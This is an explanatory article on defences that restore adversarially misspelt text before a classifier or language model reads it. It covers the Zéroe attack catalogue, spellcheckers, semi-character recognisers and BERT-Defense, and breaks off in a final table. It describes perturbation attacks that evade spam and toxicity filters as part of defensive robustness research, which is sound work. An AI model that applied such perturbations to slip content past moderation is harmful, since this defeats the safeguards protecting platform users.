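# How text defences fail on heavily corrupted input: fluent wrong restorations, ungrammatical output and words left untouched

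## Restoring attacked text before a model reads it

A restoration defence rewrites possibly attacked text into clean text before another system, the downstream model, reads it. The downstream model may be a spam filter, a toxicity classifier or a large language model. The attacks are small spelling changes that most people can read past but that cause software to make mistakes. Spammers have long misspelt words to get past filters, and users of censored or moderated platforms do much the same. Restoration copes fairly well with a few typos, but when an attack changes most of the words in a sentence, the defence tends to produce either a sensible sentence with a different meaning or ungrammatical text in which some words are still damaged.

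### Why a misspelling upsets a language model

A person reading "doctro" sees "doctor" with two letters swapped, but a language model receives only a series of numbers. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. The model then looks up a list of learned values for each number and uses those in its computation. Common words usually have their own token, while rare strings have to be assembled from fragments. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokenisers of GPT-2 and GPT-4o keep "doctor" whole but split "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". An example in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) is arguably worse, because "youneg", a typo for "young", becomes "you" and "neg", and "you" is a real word with the wrong meaning.

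Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character altered between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. But for the same amount of token disturbance, a word-level change shifted a model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as a character-level change.

Corrupted text can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a one-letter error into a tenth of the words in a set of school mathematics problems. The open model Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the clean problems, 70.6% when letters were replaced with ones from neighbouring keys, and 56.9% when adjacent letters were swapped. It still solved 84.0% when fillers such as "um" were added, which suggests that the longer prompt did not cause the drop.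 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was tested on a smaller sample, and neighbouring-key errors lowered its average accuracy over four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was larger with its reasoning mode on, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

A wrong word can cause errors even when it is correctly spelled and not split into fragments. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the prompt "The number of days in a week is", and 6 of their 14 models then got the answer wrong, although each word has its own token. This matters for any defence that substitutes words, because it may choose the wrong one.

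Models repair some of this damage themselves. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found such repair even in small models trained only on clean sequences. The repair is partial, and its failures are somewhat predictable. A simple classifier using the model's activity after its first block predicted these failures with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A restorer in front of the model

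Instead of relying on that internal repair, a developer can put a separate restorer in front of the model. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) describe the simplest form of this in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. A word recogniser W guesses the intended word at each position, and the classifier C receives only W's output, so the deployed system is C(W(text)).

One restorer can serve several downstream models, and it can learn from unlabelled text, since a developer can corrupt clean sentences automatically and train the restorer to undo the damage. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, a film review classifier built on the language model BERT was right 90.3% of the time on clean text. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% when an attacker could pick the single most damaging character edit in each review, and the defence raised it to 75%.

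However, the downstream model reads only the restored text, so any mistakes the restorer makes become part of its input.

### Ten ways to damage a sentence

Film reviews with one or two altered letters are a mild test. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) introduced a harsher one, a benchmark of spelling attacks called Zéroe. Eger and Benz chose attacks that people can mostly read through and that need no knowledge of the target model, reasoning that someone posting on social media has none. The abstract gives the number of attacks as nine, but the paper's catalogue lists ten. The table shows all ten applied to the sentence "A man is driving a car", using the examples that Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) give in *BERT-Defense* for their own whole-sentence restorer.

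| Attack | What it does to a word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Scrambles all letters except the first and last | A man is drnviig a car. |
| Full shuffle | Scrambles all letters | A amn is ginvdir a acr. |
| Disemvowel | Removes the vowels | A mn is drvng a cr. |
| Intrude | Inserts symbols or spaces between letters | A ma#n i*s driving a ca^r. |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces letters with neighbours on the keyboard | A mwn is dricing a caf. |
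| Natural typo | Substitutes real human errors from Wikipedia's edit history | A wan his driving as car. |
| Truncate | Cuts off the last letter | A man is drivin a car. |
| Segmentation | Joins neighbouring words | Aman isdriving a car. |
| Phonetic | Respells the word by its sound | Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar. |
| Visual | Replaces letters with look-alike characters | A māʰ ǐs driving e ɗār. (simplified) |

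These attacks destroy different information. An inner shuffle changes only the order of a word's letters, so a restorer that looks for anagrams has a good chance of recovering the word. Removing vowels loses letters, so "cr" could be "car", "care", "core" or "cure", and only the rest of the sentence can show which. Joined words defeat any method that relies on spaces to separate words. A dictionary check misses the natural typos "wan", "his" and "as" because all three are English words.

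Eger and Benz ran the attacks against RoBERTa, then a standard language model for classification, on three tasks: labelling parts of speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting toxic comments. Every attack lowered scores on every task. Inserted symbols removed more than 80 percentage points of the clean score on parts of speech at the highest setting, and look-alike characters removed more than 40 points on the sentence-pair task even at the lowest. The phonetic attack never removed more than about 10 points, but this is probably a poor guide to the effect of sound-alike spelling in general, since many of the generated respellings were identical to the original word. Keller and colleagues also found the phonetic attack too weak and wrote a stronger one, which produced "dreyvinn". Eger and Benz included full shuffle for completeness and did not expect people to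 read it easily.

### How much damage

Corruption strength is the share of words or characters that an attack alters, and researchers write it as p or r. In Zéroe, p is the target share of words to alter, and Eger and Benz tested low, middle and high values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At p = 0.5, an attack alters about five words in a ten-word sentence.

The same rate can mean different amounts of damage. For several Zéroe attacks, p also sets how much of each chosen word is altered, so at 0.8 the visual attack replaces about four in five letters of every word it hits. Zhu and colleagues also use r for the share of words, but their typing errors change exactly one letter in each. Tao and colleagues count characters for their letter-level noise, so a rate of 0.1 damages about 41% of five-letter words, because the chance that all five letters stay intact is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Small differences between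 home-made implementations also make published robustness figures hard to compare. *perturber* (2026), a software service with fixed definitions of 68 text alterations in 11 families, was built to address this.

Attacks can also be combined. In their hardest test, Keller and colleagues applied two randomly chosen attacks to each sentence, one after the other, both at p = 0.6. If the attacks choose words independently and every word is eligible, only 16% of words (0.4 × 0.4) escape both, or about one in a seven-word sentence. This is heavy corruption, where so many words are damaged that neither a word's spelling nor its neighbours are enough to identify it. The value of p at which corruption becomes heavy depends on the attack and on how much the surviving words reveal about the damaged ones.

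### The two failures and how to measure them

Keller and colleagues took the sentence "Two large dogs running in some grass" and respelt it by sound at p = 0.7, which gave "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass." They then passed it to two defences. BERT-Defense, which looks for a plausible sentence as a whole, returned:

> two large dogs rolling in the grass.

This is a fluent but wrong restoration. The grammar is fine and nothing in the line looks damaged, but the dogs have stopped running. The word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues returned:

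> to lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass.

Here the defence leaves every damaged word untouched. Restoration that works largely word by word can also produce poor replacements that do not fit together. The same recogniser turned a version with two attacks, "To lrg doog's rntng in sm gras", into "to long dogs ring in sm gras", which mixes wrong words with untouched ones.

Three measures recur in the evidence on these failures, and they do not always agree.

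Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning "drvng" into "driving" takes two insertions, so the distance is 2. Ignoring capitals, the fluent line above is 6 edits from the original sentence about the dogs, and the untouched line is 9 edits from it. Edit distance does not measure differences in meaning, so "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" are only one substitution apart.

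Exact recovery is the share of sentences that a defence restores perfectly. If it returns 100 of 400 test sentences letter for letter, exact recovery is 25%. Neither dog sentence would count, and neither would a near miss from the same experiments, where BERT-Defense restored "A man is riding on a boat" but wrote "in" instead of "on". Exact recovery is strict and easy to interpret, but a one-word error lowers it as much as complete gibberish does.

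MoverScore tries to capture meaning. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, use a language model to turn each word of the two sentences into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's sense in its context. Words with similar senses get vectors that lie close together. The method then finds the cheapest way to move the words of one sentence onto the words of the other:

$$\min_{F}\ \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

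Here C<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between word i of one sentence and word j of the other, and F<sub>ij</sub> is how much of word i's weight travels to word j. All the weight of both sentences has to be used up, and rarer words weigh more. (The method can also work on short runs of words in place of single ones.)

Suppose "guy, boat" is compared with "man, canoe", using equal weights and invented distances of 0.2 from "guy" to "man", 0.3 from "boat" to "canoe", and 0.9 for the crossed pairs. The smallest total distance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the two texts count as close although they share no word. Keller and colleagues report the result as a similarity, where higher is better. It is the most useful of the three for spotting a fluent sentence with a different meaning, but it is an average over words, so one wrong word among many right ones may lower it only slightly, even if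 that word reverses the message.

### Three things called refusal

Keller and colleagues write that word-by-word defences sometimes "refuse to try at all" on badly damaged words, meaning that the defences leave those words unchanged. The defence still returns a sentence, containing "wronsing" for example. It gives no warning, and the downstream model processes the sentence as usual.

Abstention means that the defence does not restore any part of an input and flags this, for example by asking the sender for a cleaner copy or passing the message to a person.

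This discussion concerns untouched words and abstention, which differ from refusing a request because of its content. A chat model that declines to write a threatening letter has interpreted the request correctly, and would refuse it even if the spelling were perfect. Such refusals are relevant here only where a bad restoration changes the request the model has to judge.

### Restoration defences in 2026

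Tao and colleagues describe spelling correction and text normalisation as still the dominant approach in production, though they expect such cleanup to help large language models less than it helps search systems that compare sentence vectors. Newer defences use a language model to rewrite the text. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) rewords inputs before classification, and trained small local models on GPT-4o's rewordings to do this. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a model to clean the text and explain each change. Denoising defences damage the text further before repairing it. DiffTextPure, from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), randomly perturbs the words of a prompt and then reconstructs a likely text, in the hope of removing an attacker's odd strings. Its designers note that this may turn a harmful request into a more benign one, which is a fluent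 but wrong restoration that helps the defender. Few text defences use diffusion, the step-by-step noise removal behind many image generators. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogued three that protect text classifiers and one for models that handle both text and images.

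## Word-by-word restoration: ungrammatical output and words left untouched

Word-by-word restoration chooses the best replacement for each word largely in isolation, with little or no check on whether the chosen words fit together. On badly damaged text, it fails by leaving a damaged word untouched or by making a false repair, which replaces the damaged word with a dictionary word that is not the original.

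Both can happen in one line. Keller and colleagues damaged a headline beginning "China gives US regulators access" until it read "hainc geive us regulafors essacf to tufai rsxrdeo". (The last two words were probably "audit records".) A spellchecker called pyspellchecker returned:

> hain give us regulators essay to tufa rsxrdeo

It repaired "regulators" and came close with "give". But "essay" and "tufa", a kind of rock, are false repairs, and "rsxrdeo" is untouched.

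### How a spellchecker picks a word

According to its documentation, pyspellchecker builds on a short program that Norvig published as *Spelling Corrector in Python 3* (2007). The program takes one word at a time and follows four steps:

1. If the word is in the dictionary, return it as it is.
2. If not, make every string that is one edit away, by deleting a letter, swapping two neighbours, changing a letter or inserting one. Keep the strings that are dictionary words.
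3. If none are, do the same with two edits.
4. If there are still none, return the word unchanged.

When several candidates remain, the program ignores the rest of the sentence and picks the one that occurs most often in a sample of about 1.1 million words. A five-letter word gives 295 one-edit strings, counting duplicates, so the search takes little compute.

pyspellchecker's *Quickstart* gives the example "hapenning". Nothing in the dictionary is one edit away, and two edits lead to "happening", "penning" and "henning", of which "happening" is the most common. The documentation recommends a limit of one edit for long words, because the two-edit search is slow. With that limit the checker would find no candidate for "hapenning" at all.

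The steps explain most of the failures in the headline. No dictionary word lies within two edits of "rsxrdeo", so step 4 applies. "Essacf" is many edits from "access" but only two from "essay". Another of Keller and colleagues' test sentences shows some less obvious failures. They damaged a line about a battle and airstrikes that "killed at least 10 militants", and pyspellchecker turned the damaged version into "theensuing battle abd airstrips killed at past 10 militants". Four things went wrong:

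- "Theensuing" is two words run together. Getting back to "ensuing" takes three deletions, which is one too many.
- "Abd" is one edit from "and", yet it stayed. The likely reason is that the word list, which comes from film subtitles, happens to contain "abd", so the checker stopped at step 1.
- "Airstrikes" had no damage. It was presumably missing from the list, and "airstrips" is two edits away. This is over-correction, meaning a change to text that was already right.
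- The attack had turned "least" into "peast", which is one edit from both "least" and "past". Any reader would choose "least" before a number, but the checker does not use the number.

A more careful checker also takes into account how common each typing error is. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, use the misspelling "acress" as an example. The most frequent of its six one-edit neighbours is "across", with about 121,000 occurrences in a large corpus against 9,300 for "actress". But dropping a "t" after a "c" is much more likely than typing "e" for "o", and multiplying each word's frequency by the probability of the error gives scores of 2.8 for "across" and 2.7 for "actress". The checker still picks "across", although the writer meant "actress" in the phrase "versatile acress whose". Adding only the words on either side makes "actress" about 210 times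 as probable as "across" before the spelling is considered. A little context can therefore decide between closely scored candidates, provided that the neighbouring words are intact.

Deliberate misspellings are harder to correct. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* by Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) includes a test on a well-known jumbled passage that most people can read. The spellchecker Enchant turned its opening, "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", into "Ecuadoran to a searcher at Brigade Nerviness". *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) applies software from the same family to disguised abuse. The software restored "ahte" to "hate", but it changed "stu*pid" to "sch*pid" and turned an obscenity with one extra letter into the surname "Fuchs", which would have left a toxicity filter with little evidence of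 abuse in either word.

Dictionary repair has not become much more useful now that it is used to clean the input to large language models. Zhu and colleagues built a repairer that flags suspicious words, then replaces each with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits. When they swapped letters in only a tenth of the words, it restored 67% of the damaged ones. A cautious variant, which allowed one edit and otherwise left the word alone, restored 70%. The false-repair rate was 22–25%. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the eight combinations of four models and two tasks, and it fell significantly in one.

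An ordinary spellchecker did slightly better in one of their other tests. Neighbouring-key errors had lowered accuracy on 100 reading questions by ten points, and the spellchecker recovered 30% of that loss, which is only three questions. With swapped letters it made results worse on both reading and mathematics, because the swapped forms often matched the wrong dictionary word.

### A recogniser that ignores letter order

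Pruthi and colleagues started from a different kind of corrector, the semi-character network that Sakaguchi and colleagues had introduced. Psychologists had found that people can read words with jumbled inner letters with little difficulty as long as the first and last letters stay in place, so the network ignores the order of the inner letters.

It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters between them. "University" becomes an initial U, a final y, and a middle with two i's and one each of n, v, e, r, s and t. "Uinervtisy" has the same first letter, last letter and middle, so the network receives identical numbers for both. Written out, the input for a word of *l* letters is

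$$x=\Big[\,c_1,\;\; c_l,\;\; \sum_{j=2}^{l-1} c_j\,\Big]$$

where c<sub>j</sub> is a list of 66 numbers, one for each possible character, with a 1 for the character in position j and 0 everywhere else. The three lists joined together make 198 numbers per word.

These inputs go into a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of the words it has processed. Pruthi and colleagues ran it in both directions, so the memory at each position can reflect the words on both sides. The network uses this memory to compute a probability for every word in a vocabulary of about 10,000, then outputs the most likely one. One possible output is "unknown". To train the network, they damaged words in film reviews with random edits (an inner letter swapped, dropped, added or mistyped) and adjusted it until it predicted the originals.

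The encoding prevents swaps of a word's inner letters from affecting the recogniser. With one version of the defence in place, a BERT sentiment classifier labelled 88.3% of reviews correctly, both with no attack and when an attacker could swap letters in one or two places. Dropped letters are harder to recover. Sakaguchi and colleagues' own network recognised 99.0% of jumbled words but 85.7% of words with a letter missing.

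The method depends on the first and last letters of each word, so it is weakest when those are corrupted. Keller and colleagues' phonetic attack had turned "running" into "wronsing", which has the wrong first letter and the wrong middle. The network also read "peast" as "past", which starts with the same letter, rather than "least". In another sentence it changed "ix", a typo for "is", into "imax", which is plausible for a network trained on film reviews. On MoverScore, which measures similarity in meaning, the defence scored 0.520 when Keller and colleagues shuffled only the inner letters in 30% of words, and 0.277 when they shuffled all the letters.

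### Why the network makes little use of context

Although the memory contains information about neighbouring words, the network's output on heavily damaged text looks much like a spellchecker's. Keller and colleagues concluded from this output that the network "mainly seems to restore the words individually". They did not examine its internals, but the way it learns makes their conclusion plausible.

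During training, each word has at most one small edit, and its letters are usually enough to identify it, so learning to rely on neighbouring words helps little. Sakaguchi and colleagues varied how many words back the training updates reached, from one to ten, and accuracy stayed between 98.7% and 99.0%, with no significant difference. They explain that context is rarely needed to distinguish two words with the same encoding. Such pairs still account for many of the remaining errors. For example, "there" and "three" have the same first and last letters and the same middle letters in a different order, as do "form" and "from".

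The network picks the most likely word at each position separately, and no later step scores the finished sentence. It can therefore output "to long dogs ring in sm gras". "Long" is a reasonable guess for "lrg" and "ring" for "rntng", but no step compares "long dogs ring" with "large dogs running".

The design can still use context. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, trained a semi-character network on more realistic misspellings and tested it on 4,660 sentences with one ambiguous error each, such as "whitch" for either "which" or "witch". A corrector that ignores context always gives the same answer for the same misspelling, so it can be right at most half the time. The network corrected 86.6% of the errors, while the spellchecker Aspell corrected 10.1%. On a smaller set of 322 sentences that the researchers pruned by hand, the network's score fell to 65.9%, still above half.

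In those tests, the text around the misspelling was intact apart from the writer's other mistakes, so the network can learn to use clean context. Keller and colleagues' sentences show what happens when hardly any clean context is left.

### Three policies for an unknown word

A network with a 10,000-word vocabulary will often predict "unknown", so the designer has to decide what the system does in those cases. Pruthi and colleagues call this the backoff and tried three versions.

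*Pass-through* leaves the word unchanged, even if it is damaged. This preserves rare words that were spelled correctly. The later NeuSpell toolkit also uses this policy.

*Neutral backoff* replaces the word with "a", on the reasoning that "a" is about equally common in positive and negative reviews and so should not push a sentiment classifier either way. The replacement discards whatever the damaged word meant.

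*Background backoff* passes only the words that the first recogniser could not identify to a second recogniser, trained on a larger set of film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. The second recogniser is limited to these words because it has more words to confuse and is therefore less precise.

Pruthi and colleagues damaged every word of four letters or more, except very common ones, and counted the words that were wrong after restoration. The word error rate was 10.2% with pass-through, 10.6% with neutral backoff and 6.9% with the background model. Words absent from the smaller training set made up 5.25% of the test text, or about half of the errors with pass-through and neutral backoff, and could be recovered only with the larger vocabulary. The larger recogniser alone had an error rate of 8.7%.

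They then put each version in front of BERT and let an attacker try every permitted edit until BERT misclassified the review. The table gives the results, with the spellchecker After the Deadline for comparison.

| Defence | Word error rate | Accuracy, no attack | One-character attack | Two-character attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
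| Pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |

These 2019 results are for a classifier that is now small and old, but they were strong evidence for restoration at the time. Training BERT on attacked examples, the obvious alternative, gave only 47.0% accuracy against one-character attacks, and all three backoffs did far better.

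Surprisingly, neutral backoff made the most word errors of the three but gave the best protection. The background model made about a third fewer errors but protected slightly less well.

### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the share of attacked versions of a sentence that reach the classifier as different inputs. For a recogniser W it is

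$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\,\dots,\,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here s′<sub>1</sub> to s′<sub>n</sub> are the attacked versions of a sentence s, V converts restored text into the numbers the classifier takes as input, #<sub>u</sub> counts the distinct results, and 𝔼<sub>s</sub> is the average over sentences.

Take an invented case with ten misspellings of "beautiful". The recogniser identifies six of them and predicts "unknown" for the other four.

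- With neutral backoff, the classifier can receive only "beautiful" or "a". Two distinct inputs out of ten give a sensitivity of 0.2.
- With pass-through, it can receive "beautiful" or any of four different damaged strings, so the sensitivity is 0.5.
- With a background model that gets two of the four right and guesses "bountiful" and "dutiful" for the others, it can receive three different words, and the sensitivity is 0.3.

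The background model makes two errors here and neutral backoff makes four, but all four are the same. Word error rate averages over all the damage, whereas an attacker picks the worst case and needs only one version that works. If each distinct wrong input has an independent 10% chance of fooling the classifier, a review survives 90% of the time with neutral backoff, 81% with the background model (0.9²) and 66% with pass-through (0.9⁴).

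The measured sensitivities have the same order. For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, as BERT does, sensitivity was 11.3% with neutral backoff, 14.7% with the background model and 30.3% with pass-through. Classifiers that read only whole words treat all unknown strings alike, so every damaged word passed through has the same effect. For these classifiers, pass-through and neutral backoff had the same sensitivity (11.3%) and the same accuracy against one-character attacks (63.2%). The background model had a sensitivity of 13.1% and an accuracy of 59.6%.

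The explanation seems broadly right but incomplete. In a classifier that read both words and characters, pass-through had by far the highest sensitivity, yet it tied with neutral backoff at 61.5%. The choice of "a" probably helps too, since a word with no sentiment is less likely to mislead a sentiment classifier than a wrong adjective. Sensitivity is also a share, not a count, so it is a poor guide to which attacks are worse. With neutral backoff it was 0.8% for added letters and 19.7% for dropped ones, yet added letters did more harm to BERT. There are many more ways to add a letter than to drop one, so even a small share of them can give an attacker many chances.

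Low sensitivity was not enough against a stronger attacker. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker put one typo in every word, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two per sentence. Even "the movie was miserable" then has more than 430 million possible versions. They tested neutral backoff with BERT on six language tasks, and average accuracy fell from 78.2% without an attack to 35.3% with one. On film reviews alone, accuracy under attack was 53.2%.

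Their alternative takes the idea behind sensitivity much further. It groups words that share possible typos and replaces every member of a group with the same token, so that most attacks leave the classifier's input unchanged. They call this property stability and weigh it against fidelity, which is how well the tokens still tell different sentences apart. Mapping every sentence to one token would be perfectly stable but useless. Their best compromise kept 71.3% accuracy against all the typos the attack allowed, but lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The method also no longer restores text, so neither a person nor a downstream model that had not been trained on the tokens could recover the original sentence from its output.

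### What the neutral word costs

Replacing unknown words with "a" does little harm in film reviews, where a few adjectives often show the reviewer's opinion. Pruthi and colleagues also tried it on paraphrase detection, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Neutral backoff lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text in this task from 89% to 84%. It had replaced some correctly spelled names of people, companies and places that were missing from the vocabulary. If the names of two companies are both replaced, a sentence saying that one sued the other becomes "a sued a", which doesn't show who sued whom.

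Pass-through kept the full 89% on clean text. It also beat neutral backoff against one-character attacks, 84.5% to 82.5%, but fell behind against two-character attacks, 81.5% to 82.5%. The test had 200 sentence pairs, so a one-point gap is two pairs. Still, the ranking from the film reviews does not hold for every task, and the best policy for unknown words depends on whether the task needs them.

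Jones and colleagues found a similar loss across their six tasks, where the neutral defence lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by 8 points on average. The drop was 4.2 points on film reviews and 16.2 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another.

Like neutral backoff, the semi-character defence that Keller and colleagues tested can spoil clean text. Given "Two large dogs rnnng in some grss", it produced "throw large dogs running in some grss". It repaired "rnnng" but left "grss" untouched and changed "Two", which was already correct. On sentences that had not been attacked, it introduced more errors than pyspellchecker did.

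### Borderline cases

A defence that restores text word by word can still produce a fluent but wrong sentence. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns robots that follow written instructions, describes a word-by-word spellchecker whose word list contains "pen" but not "pan", so it changes "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray". A single wrong noun like this usually leaves the grammar intact. Word-by-word methods produce ungrammatical text when several repairs go wrong together.

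Here, an untouched word means a damaged word that the defence fails to change, so a rare name correctly left alone does not count. But the software cannot distinguish the two. Norvig's program includes a check that "quintessential", which is missing from its dictionary, comes back unchanged, and the same step would return "rsxrdeo" unchanged. Dictionaries often lack real words. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 100,000-word dictionary that contained only 73% of the distinct words in a set of web searches; "mallorca" was among those missing.

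Designers can make a checker more cautious, so that it changes a word x to a candidate w only when

$$\log P(w\mid x)-\log P(x\mid x)>\theta$$

that is, when the candidate is more probable than the word as typed by some margin θ. A larger margin protects more names and leaves more damaged words in place. No setting removes both errors, because the evidence for a rare name and for a mangled common word can be the same.

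Some output, such as "Sch*pid", is neither a false repair nor untouched. It differs from what the attacker typed but is still not a word. It is best grouped with the untouched words because the damage remains visible. The neutral "a" is by definition a false repair, since it is a valid word and almost never the original, but it removes information without adding a wrong claim.

The hardest case is a damaged word that is also a real word. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25–40% of spelling errors produce valid English words, and a dictionary check passes all of them at its first step. Numbers are worse, because an attacker who swaps the digits of 15 gets 51, which is just as valid. Zhu and colleagues looked at mathematics problems that models had solved correctly before letters and digits were swapped. After the swaps, the models failed on 77% of the problems where a number had changed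 and on 33% of the rest. By the definition used here, 51 is a word left untouched, but neither a spellchecker nor a reader of the restored text would have reason to suspect it.

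## Whole-sentence restoration: fluent sentences that say something else

Whole-sentence restoration looks for words that fit both the damaged letters and one another. When it fails, it usually produces a fluent but wrong restoration, a grammatical and plausible sentence that means something different from the original. The best-documented case is BERT-Defense, which Keller and colleagues compared with pyspellchecker, Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, and people.

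Even light damage can cause this failure. In one example, an attack had cut the last letter off three words, leaving "Two larg dog runnin in some grass". BERT-Defense returned "a large dog running in some grass". "Dog" is a valid English word, but "two large dog" is ungrammatical, and BERT-Defense fixed the grammar by changing "Two", which the attack had not touched, instead of restoring the s in "dogs". The recogniser left the sentence unchanged, and most people reading it would still picture two dogs.

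### What counts as fluent but wrong

The table shows what BERT-Defense did with three other damaged versions of "Two large dogs running in some grass".

| Damaged text | Output of BERT-Defense | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two large dogs runningin some grass. | two large dogs running in some grass. | None |
| Twolarge dogs running income graas. | two large dogs running into grass. | The dogs are now entering the grass |
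| To lrg doog's rntng in sm gras | to the dogs running in the grass. | The number and size of the dogs are gone |

A paraphrase also changes words, but it keeps the meaning. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022), a paper on scoring machine translations and summaries, treats two texts as equivalent when each follows from the other. In one of its test sentences, trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year. Changing the amount to "more than $814 billion" changes the meaning, although the result looks more like the original than the paraphrase "more than one hundred billion dollars" does.

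BERT-Defense produces paraphrases too. Some are harmless, such as "air strikes" for "airstrikes" in the sentence about the 10 militants, and "in a boat" for "on a boat". But it also restored "wronsing in sum grass" as "rolling in the grass", which changes the meaning because dogs can roll without running.

A false repair of a single word, as with "rolling", can be enough to make the whole sentence a fluent but wrong restoration. Often, though, the wrong word clashes with its neighbours and the sentence is not fluent, as in the spellchecker's "killed at past 10 militants".

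Language models also invent false answers to clean questions, but that is a different error from a bad restoration, which misstates what somebody wrote. Suppose a user types "The Eifel Towr is in Rme". The correct restoration is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which is false. A restorer that changed "Rme" to "Paris" would be making an error, even though the resulting sentence is true.

### How BERT-Defense rebuilds a sentence

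Keller and colleagues built BERT-Defense from an edit-distance calculation and two existing language models, BERT and GPT, and did not train it on any attack. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can estimate which words fit a gap. GPT, the 2018 ancestor of OpenAI's current models, estimates how likely a whole sentence is.

The calculation starts with spelling. BERT-Defense compares each damaged string with the entries in BERT's dictionary, about 30,000 words and word fragments, and counts the edits between them. A swap of two neighbouring letters counts as one edit. It then converts the distances into probabilities:

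$$P(w\mid\tilde w)=\frac{e^{-d(w,\tilde w)}}{\sum_{v}e^{-d(v,\tilde w)}}$$

Here w̃ is the damaged string, w is a candidate word, d is the number of edits between them, and the sum runs over all candidates v. Each extra edit divides a candidate's probability by e, or about 2.7. If there were only three candidates, at distances 1, 2 and 3, they would get 67%, 24% and 9%.

Unlike a spellchecker, BERT-Defense considers alternatives to a word even when that word is in its dictionary. Keller and colleagues assume that an attacker may have changed any word and that the defence cannot know which ones. In "sum grass", "sum" is therefore only the leading candidate for the first word. Its distance from the observed string is 0, compared with 2 for "some" and 3 for "the", so "sum" starts out about 20 times as probable as "the" (e³ ≈ 20).

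Corrupted text can have wrong spaces as well as wrong letters, so BERT-Defense also matches dictionary entries to parts of a string. It can treat "theensuing" as one badly spelt word or as "the" followed by "ensuing". A segmentation is one way of dividing the whole sentence into dictionary entries. A sentence of eight strings that can each be divided in three ways has 3⁸, or 6,561, segmentations. BERT-Defense uses at most ten, and gives those with fewer total edits a higher probability.

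To take context into account, BERT-Defense then hides one position in each segmentation and uses BERT to compute how well every dictionary entry would fit there. Because the surrounding words may also be damaged, the program gives BERT a weighted average of the candidates' vectors at each position instead of choosing one candidate. For example, "wronsing" becomes a blend of "running", "rolling" and other words with similar spellings. BERT wasn't trained on such blends, but Keller and colleagues found that they worked well.

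The program multiplies the two probabilities for each candidate:

$$\text{score}(w)=P(w\mid\tilde w)\times P(w\mid c)$$

where c is the context. Both "running" and "rolling" are three edits from "wronsing", so their spelling probabilities are equal. If BERT gives "rolling" 6% and "running" 3% (invented figures), "rolling" gets twice the score. The change from "sum" to "the" must have taken much more, because the context had to outweigh a 20-fold advantage in spelling. When the letters say little about a word, its neighbours largely decide what replaces it.

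The program replaces the old scores in the blend with the new ones, hides another position, and repeats the process for twice as many rounds as there are positions. A good early repair gives BERT better context for later words, while a bad one presumably makes the context worse.

BERT-Defense picks the highest-scoring entry at each position only after these rounds, producing one sentence per segmentation. GPT then scores how predictable each sentence is. The program turns those scores into probabilities, multiplies each by its segmentation's earlier probability, and returns the sentence with the highest result.

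Keller and colleagues removed the parts of their system one at a time and tested what remained on sentences with two random attacks at p = 0.3. Removing the edit distances did the most harm. Removing BERT also lowered the MoverScore considerably, while removing GPT made no real difference. The fluency of the output therefore seems to come mainly from the repeated rounds with BERT, and only a little from GPT's final comparison of whole sentences.

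They also built a second version that uses knowledge of the attacks, which they call domain-specific. The original version is attack-agnostic. The domain-specific version makes certain edits cheaper, such as replacing a letter with a look-alike, deleting a symbol that recurs within a word, or adding vowels to a word that has none. For scrambled letters it uses an anagram distance:

$$d_A=2m+1$$

where m is the number of letters that appear in one word but not the other. "Hainc" is three ordinary edits from "china" but contains exactly the same letters, so m is 0 and the distance falls to 1. The program uses whichever distance is smaller.

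### One headline, four restorations

All the methods fail on the headline about China and audit records, in which two random attacks at p = 0.6 damaged six of the eight words. The table gives the attack-agnostic output alongside the others, with each line's edit distance from the original.

| Restorer | Text | Edits from the original |
|---|---|---|
| (Original) | china gives us regulators access to audit records | 0 |
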